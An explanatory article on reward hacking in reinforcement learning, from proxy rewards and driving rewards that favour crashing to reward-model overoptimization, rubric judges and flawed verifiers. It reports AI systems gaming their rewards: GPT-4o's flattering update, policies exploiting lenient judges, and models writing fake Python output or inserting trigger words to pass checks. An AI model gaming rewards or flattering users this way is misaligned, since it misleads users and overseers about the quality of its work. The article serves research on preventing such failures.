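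Even among policies that score well on the proxy, the one with the higher proxy reward can have the lower true reward. Suppose policy C always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, which gives the highest possible proxy reward, 2, and a true reward of 2. Policy D always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time, which gives a proxy reward of 1.99 and a true reward of 2.99. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises however narrow the range of near-best policies is, and also for policies that are almost, but not entirely, free of randomness.

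The result changes when the set of policies is finite, like the robot's eight always-or-never cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward and stopping just before it reverses the order of any pair of policies. At that point the pair is tied, which does not count as a reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

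The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be one. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. This proxy is unhackable for the eight plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but a lower true value (2.5 versus 3).

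A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues call the standard that a proxy be unhackable "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues still conclude that designers must prevent hacking by limiting either the possible policies or the amount of optimization. Small networks and coarse actions, which did less harm in experiments by Pan and colleagues, limit the possible policies, but they also limit how good a policy can become.

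### Driving rewards under which crashing pays

Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards themselves, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for flaws in other researchers' published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for missing information. They also proposed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning.

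| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring results |
| 2. Order of outcomes | People agree that one drive is better, but the other earns more |
| 3. Tolerance for risk | The reward accepts more danger than people would |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies repeat bad behavior that the reward encourages |
| 5. Missing factors | The reward leaves out something that matters |
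| 6. Redundant factors | The reward counts the same result twice |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent did well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task or reward |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine of the rewards, and under seven of those the car that crashed earned more than the parked one.

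*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, shows how easily a plausible reward can favor crashing over staying parked. Suppose a car gets 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for crashing. A car that completes four stretches and crashes gets 3, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. One published reward, from a 2019 highway study, gives 0.5 per time step at 60 km/h and subtracts 10 for a collision. After 20 steps at that speed, the car has accumulated enough reward to offset the collision penalty.

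The third check is to calculate the crash rate at which driving is no better than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that completes five trips for every crash earns 50 and loses 50, so it breaks even. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. For the car to break even at one crash every million kilometers, the penalty would have to be about 1,000,000 instead of 50.

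None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for those drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where such a standard doesn't apply.)

These rewards can still train a careful driver, since finishing the trip earns more than crashing. The flaw matters most when a policy can't finish the trip reliably, perhaps because it is poorly trained or the road is icy. In that case it shouldn't drive, but the reward still favors driving.

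A small crash penalty may help early in training, when a car crashes often and might learn from a heavy penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

The other checks also revealed problems. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, for example to reward staying in the center of the lane. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail had a guarantee like that of Ng and colleagues. All eight research groups that described their design process had used trial and error. This may explain why Knox and colleagues found no glaring loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and removed them.

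The checks take judgment and time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards, and argued that people can't realistically check by hand for every behavior a reward might mistakenly encourage.

### A score for the reward itself

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns the second check into a number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it. A person compares pairs of rollouts and says which is better. A program then computes the return of each rollout and counts how often the two rankings agree. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

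$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the person's judgment, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment.

With rewards of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an average return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the reward had ranked the gamble and staying parked equally, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

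A designer can compute the coefficient without training a policy, so testing a reward takes only moments once people have compared the rollouts. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient when all the rollouts have the same starting conditions, because it shifts their returns by the same amount.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps designers. Eleven practitioners, six of whom saw the coefficient, adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

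### Preferences over imagined outcomes

Producing real rollouts to compare can be slow or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, looked for a way to design a reward without rollouts. They used the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues, with two target rewards for each.

The simplest approach is to describe the goal to a language model and ask it to write the reward as code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3, giving it no description of the goal, a realistic one, or a very detailed one written by a model that had seen the target reward's code. The detailed epidemic description even included specific trade-offs, for example that one more percentage point of the population in critical condition was as bad as going from no restrictions to the strictest ones.

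Their own method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), has two stages. First, two copies of the language model play a stakeholder and a facilitator discussing what people might care about. The discussion produces a short list of measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules, with a likely range for each.

Then a program generates outcomes by picking random values within those ranges. It selects pairs that differ in at most two features and whose ranking is still uncertain given the labeler's earlier answers. The labeler chooses the better outcome in each pair, for example between few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The program finds feature weights that fit these choices, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features.

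The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between each resulting reward and its target, measured on 500 simulated rollouts. Both methods used the detailed description. In EARS, the language model used it to choose between the imagined outcomes.

| Target reward | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, with political cost | 0.14 at most | 0.32 |
| Epidemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
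| Glucose, mainly health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, mainly cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Writing the reward directly worked perfectly when the target was a single quantity, average speed. It did badly on the first target for each task, all of which combine several terms. On the first glucose target, it scored 0.21 with the detailed description, hardly better than the 0.16 with no description. This may be partly because the detailed description mentioned a nonlinear measure of risk without giving its formula.

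EARS did better in five of the six rows, but its scores of 0.20 and 0.32 are still poor. With the realistic descriptions, it again did much better than direct writing on glucose risk (0.85 against 0.27), but it did worse on the first traffic target (about zero against 0.27).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried EARS with 2,000 choices based on the target reward, with some random error. It scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two epidemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the glucose targets. These scores may be too high. The target rewards can't score imagined outcomes directly, so the researchers generated the choices with a substitute, which they had fitted to the same 500 rollouts they later used for the test.

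No people took part, so it is unclear whether people could judge imagined outcomes sensibly, especially impossible ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also used simulated choices on these tasks, and explains that collecting enough judgments from human experts would cost too much.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train any policies on the new rewards. The coefficient therefore measures how well each reward ranks a sample of existing behavior, not what an agent would do to maximize that reward. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward could fall sharply even when the proxy correlated well with it on such samples.

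### From the simulator to the road

In a simulator, researchers can compute the true reward for every policy, which a city or a health department can rarely do. They can also change only the agent's strength. The experiments by Pan and colleagues therefore show that a stronger agent can turn a usable proxy into a harmful one. Because the researchers chose the nine proxies to be flawed, the results don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

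Simulated people also follow fixed rules. The human drivers in the traffic simulator speed up when the road is clear and slow down behind other cars. Real drivers stuck on a ramp would complain or find another route, and the operator would soon learn of the problem. An agent can also exploit a bug in the simulator. Some Riverraid agents found one that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which let them survive without shooting and earn a high proxy reward.

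Even a perfect reward can favor the wrong policy if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the reward is 12 for a fast trip, 10 for a slow trip and −50 for a crash, and slow cars crash on 1% of trips. If fast cars also crash on 1% of trips in the simulator, driving fast earns 11.4 on average and driving slowly earns 9.4. If fast cars really crash on 5% of trips, driving fast earns only 8.9, so driving slowly is actually better.

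*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when policies can vary their probabilities freely. Limiting the choice to a finite set of policies guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but it gives no similar guarantee for simulators. The paper derives a weaker guarantee for designers who can tolerate small errors, but it holds only over a limited planning horizon.

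## Chat assistants: a learned model in place of human judges

For a chat assistant, human judgment is often the closest thing to the true objective. No formula measures whether an explanation is clear or a story is good, though a reader can usually say which of two answers is better. But at one minute per answer, a person would need 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to make 100,000 evaluations. With 512 answers per update, each policy update would also have to wait eight and a half hours for those judgments.

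Judging answers gets harder as models improve. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as models write longer reasoning and take more steps. On tasks near or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

Developers therefore ask people about a small sample of answers and train a reward model to predict what they would say about the rest.

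### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work with modern neural networks. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari games, with people judging less than 1% of the behavior. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted and learned from the rewards that the reward model predicted.
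2. A program took pairs of clips from this behavior, each one to two seconds long, and a person said which clip was better, or that they were equal or impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

People compared clips instead of scoring them because they were much more consistent that way. To turn comparisons into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of r_A and clip B a total of r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

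$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A's rewards total 2 and B's total 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks A. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If three people in four prefer A, the difference that fits best is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would fit just as well, and the researchers rescaled the rewards before using them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction below 95% and stops one slip from distorting the reward.

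With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. When a program instead used the true reward to make 1,400 comparisons, the robots did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behavior that usually leads to success. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method could also teach behavior for which nobody had a reward function. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

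The contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. A day of training on a rented machine cost about $25, including all the reward model's scores. If such a run covered 4 million frames, as one of their experiments did, computing cost about 0.0006 cents per frame, roughly a thousandth of the price of a human label. They estimated that the reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000, so without it the labor would have cost around $36,000.

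Repeating the loop was essential. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. As a result, the player in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endlessly repeating rallies unlike anything in the early clips.

### What the substitution costs

Language-model developers adopted the same approach, using whole answers instead of clips. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to carefully measure what happens when a policy optimizes such a model too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

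Measuring this with real people would have taken too many labels, so the researchers used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward in place of human judgments. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

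They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is than under the initial policy, then average over the answers. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gold score R:

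$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's flaws reduce it. If α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n curve, the true reward peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

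With these coefficients, best-of-n would never get that far in practice, because reaching d = 5 takes about 200 billion answers per question. With a worse proxy, for which β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers.

The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gradually, returning to zero at 2.7 times the distance of its peak instead of twice. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and reaches zero at 7.4. But reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther for the same gain, so a given d doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods.

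Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They explain the rise and fall by two kinds of error. Random error in the proxy makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy does. If the noise varies as much as true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is truly better by only 1 point on average. The true reward falls only if the proxy is wrong in a particular direction about answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

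### Larger reward models, more data and fresh labels

Larger proxies were more robust, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to where it started. This worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

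Their curve also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels could help. If developers retrain the reward model k times along the way, and α and β stay the same each time, the true reward at a given d is higher by βd ln k. In the example with β = 0.5, four rounds of labels would raise the true reward at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5.1. They derived this increase from the formula and did not test it.

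*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. The reinforcement learning curve fit DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they proved that the true gain is at most

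$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows in proportion to d, like the early part of the curves above. Once K passes the other term, moving the policy farther cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The more comparisons developers have, the farther they can safely optimize.

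But the limit grows slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2%), but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, so the rule still needs testing with real training and human labels.

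### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Another source of error is that people's ratings may differ from what they want or need. A reward model that predicts the ratings perfectly will reproduce this difference, and a gold model cannot be used to detect it.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are plentiful and need no paid labelers, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

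The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. It also believes the clicks probably contributed, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

The checks before release missed this. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because, like the reward, it relied partly on whether people liked an answer at the time.

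OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from the effects of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the clicks contributed to the flattery.

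### Judges with a checklist

Developers can ask an existing language model to grade answers instead of training a reward model on ratings. The language model often grades with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a simple check against a known answer is a special case, a rubric with only one criterion.

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for naming the likely cause, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that does everything except name the cause earns 7 out of 10, a reward of 0.7. A person can read the rubric and see what the reward favors, which is much harder with the single number from a reward model.

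Judges cost more than ordinary reward models because a reward model only reads an answer and outputs a number, while a judge also reads the rubric and may write an explanation for every criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with five passes through 12,519 medical questions. Their algorithm compares several answers to each question, so the judge had to grade at least 125,000 answers. At one cent each, grading would cost at least $1,250 per run, which makes a cheap judge tempting.

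One study compared the small model GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, which is substantially more expensive to run, to see how a cheap judge affects training. A panel of three stronger models checked the results on medical and science questions. It was too expensive to use as the reward, so it graded only 300 test questions per subject at regular intervals. HealthBench is a separate test with rubrics written by physicians.

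| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| The same for science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end |

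GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria on answers from the untrained model, but by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was wrong. The second figure covers only newly credited criteria, so the two are not directly comparable. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the cheaper one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims the answer only implied, or for being on the right topic.

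These errors are mostly bias rather than noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and random noise. The bias might favor long or flattering answers, and it can keep growing as training continues.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program calculates how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the runs with the cheap judge should have stopped earlier.

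### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The better judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

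In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Over training, answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the link between this change and the rubrics' balance is a correlation, and that they did not test rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each configuration only once, and all their evaluators were models.

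Two proposed remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at every training step, so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. To detect hacking, it looks for a growing difference between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, since a constant difference may only mean that one judge gives higher scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in a rubric before training. Random omission alone seems unlikely to fix the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because if a rubric mostly rewards additions, a random part of it will too.

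### Does a more accurate judge train a better assistant?

A benchmark is a fixed set of answers with known rankings. It can help developers choose a reward model or judge for some uses but not others.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one good answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests.

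In reinforcement learning, a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy. Of the 17 reward models used for training, those built from the same starting model as the policy produced about equally good policies with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the starting models differed, and some of the benchmark's top scorers then barely improved the policy. A low score still identified bad reward models.

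Razin and colleagues partly explain this. They proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, where only the order of the answers matters. Reinforcement learning also needs scores that are spread far enough apart, as described earlier. Across six reward models in their experiments, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six models and one was deliberately built to have perfect accuracy and low variance.

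Two judges with similar benchmark results can lead to opposite outcomes. In *R-Align* (2026), policies trained with the judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B both earned steadily more reward. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that only answer "A" or "B". The gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes 79% of the time. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model gave higher ratings to the best stories from policies trained with the answer-only judges. Their lead averaged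 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, and was clearly larger than chance would explain in five of the eight cases.

More training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

Larger judges helped, as in the 2022 results, even when they were larger than the policy. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, replacing an answer-only judge of the same size with one of 14 billion raised the policy's best rating from 1,488 to 1,719. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The largest peaked at about step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended, around step 460. Gao and colleagues found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence,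 but they were measuring distance from the initial policy, not training steps, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

This does not establish that reasoning makes judges worse for training policies. Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning and answer-only judges with different methods, and the gold model was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may share the preferences of the judges it favored. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained with answer-only judges won 42, which is close to even. Policies also lost variety despite high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line.

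## Mathematics and code: automatic checks that are sometimes wrong

A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming without human judgment. It compares a final number with the known solution, or runs a program on test cases and checks the output. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become the main way to improve how language models reason.

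The verifier, which checks the answer, usually gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is closer to the true objective than a reward model's prediction of what people would like, and it usually takes little compute (some checks on code are slow, as the next section explains). But verifiers make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Eight answers to one question

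During training, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the verifier marks each one. The algorithm then compares each mark with the group's average. In the most common family of methods, answer i receives an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is its reward, μ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. The advantage replaces the return R in the policy-gradient formula, so answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight.

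| Answers accepted | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every advantage is 0, which is why a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. The formula itself gives 0/0 in these rows, but programs add a tiny number to σ, which makes the result 0. If a verifier accepts all eight answers, the model learns nothing from them, even if only three are right.

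Groups in which all attempts are accepted or all are rejected become more common as the policy improves. With eight attempts per group, they make up less than 1% of groups at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%.

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on rules to train its reasoning model R1. One rule checked the final answer, given in a specified format, against the known solution, and another ran code on test cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company did not use a learned reward model on these tasks because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computing and complicates the process.

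Other research supports the first reason. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of mathematics verifiers by Huang and colleagues. Verifiers based on language models were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but they were easier to hack and led to worse policies.

Rule-based verifiers still make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a program that fails only in a case the tests don't cover. A false negative is a right answer that it rejects, perhaps because of an unexpected format.

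### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, whatever the answers look like. If a share p of the policy's answers is right, then

$$\text{average reward} = b + (a - b)\,p$$

As long as a is larger than b, the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, each improvement in p raises the average reward half as much as it would with a perfect verifier. The verifier's random errors also add noise to the reward, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction.

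Most real verifier errors depend on the answer being checked. A test suite with no empty-list case, for example, will accept every program that fails only on empty lists. The policy can then raise b instead of p by writing more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

This distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about false positives. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, training is robust to false positives, and any reward hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. Egashira and colleagues point out that earlier studies with reassuring results had mostly flipped marks at random.

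### Delay, plateau or collapse

To see what systematic errors do, Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. The table shows how often the models were right on 500 test questions.

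| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
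| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false negatives mostly slowed learning. When the verifier rejected a common format, the models stopped using it and then learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues describe all these cases as delays, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 percentage points short after 500 steps.

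Accepting answers within 10% of the correct one limited how much the models could learn. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close. Almost every group then matched the last row of the earlier table, with all answers accepted and no advantage for being exactly right. The gain before that point may also be smaller than it looks, because Qwen was right 53.3% of the time before any training when it chose words less randomly.

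Models rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of an answer and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, but models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling Python code and made up the output without running it. One such answer to the example above was −33.05, while the right answer is 79.637.

The group calculation suggests why this behavior took over. Suppose that one of eight answers is right, another is wrong but contains "python", and the verifier accepts only these two. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so the policy becomes more likely both to do careful arithmetic and to write fake code. But fake code passes every time, while careful arithmetic passes only when the result is right. Once every answer contains "python", all the advantages are 0, so the updates don't move the policy back toward arithmetic.

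### Why the error rate did not predict the outcome

A developer might expect a verifier with fewer errors to be safer, but these experiments contradict that in several ways.

- One verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. Learning was only delayed. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector.
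- Another accepted answers that were too high by up to a set margin but not those that were too low, or the reverse. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a verifier with the same margin on both sides, yet it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.
- The trigger phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, so the verifier began by accepting roughly an eighth of the wrong answers. The final accuracy was 2%. Verifiers that accepted a random half of wrong answers allowed an accuracy of more than 80%.

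Egashira and colleagues found that two other numbers were more informative: how often the trigger appears before training, and its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the trigger appears in one right answer (advantage +1.73) and one wrong answer (−0.58). Its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = 0.58, so the trigger tends to go with right answers.

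They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger. The table shows four of them.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

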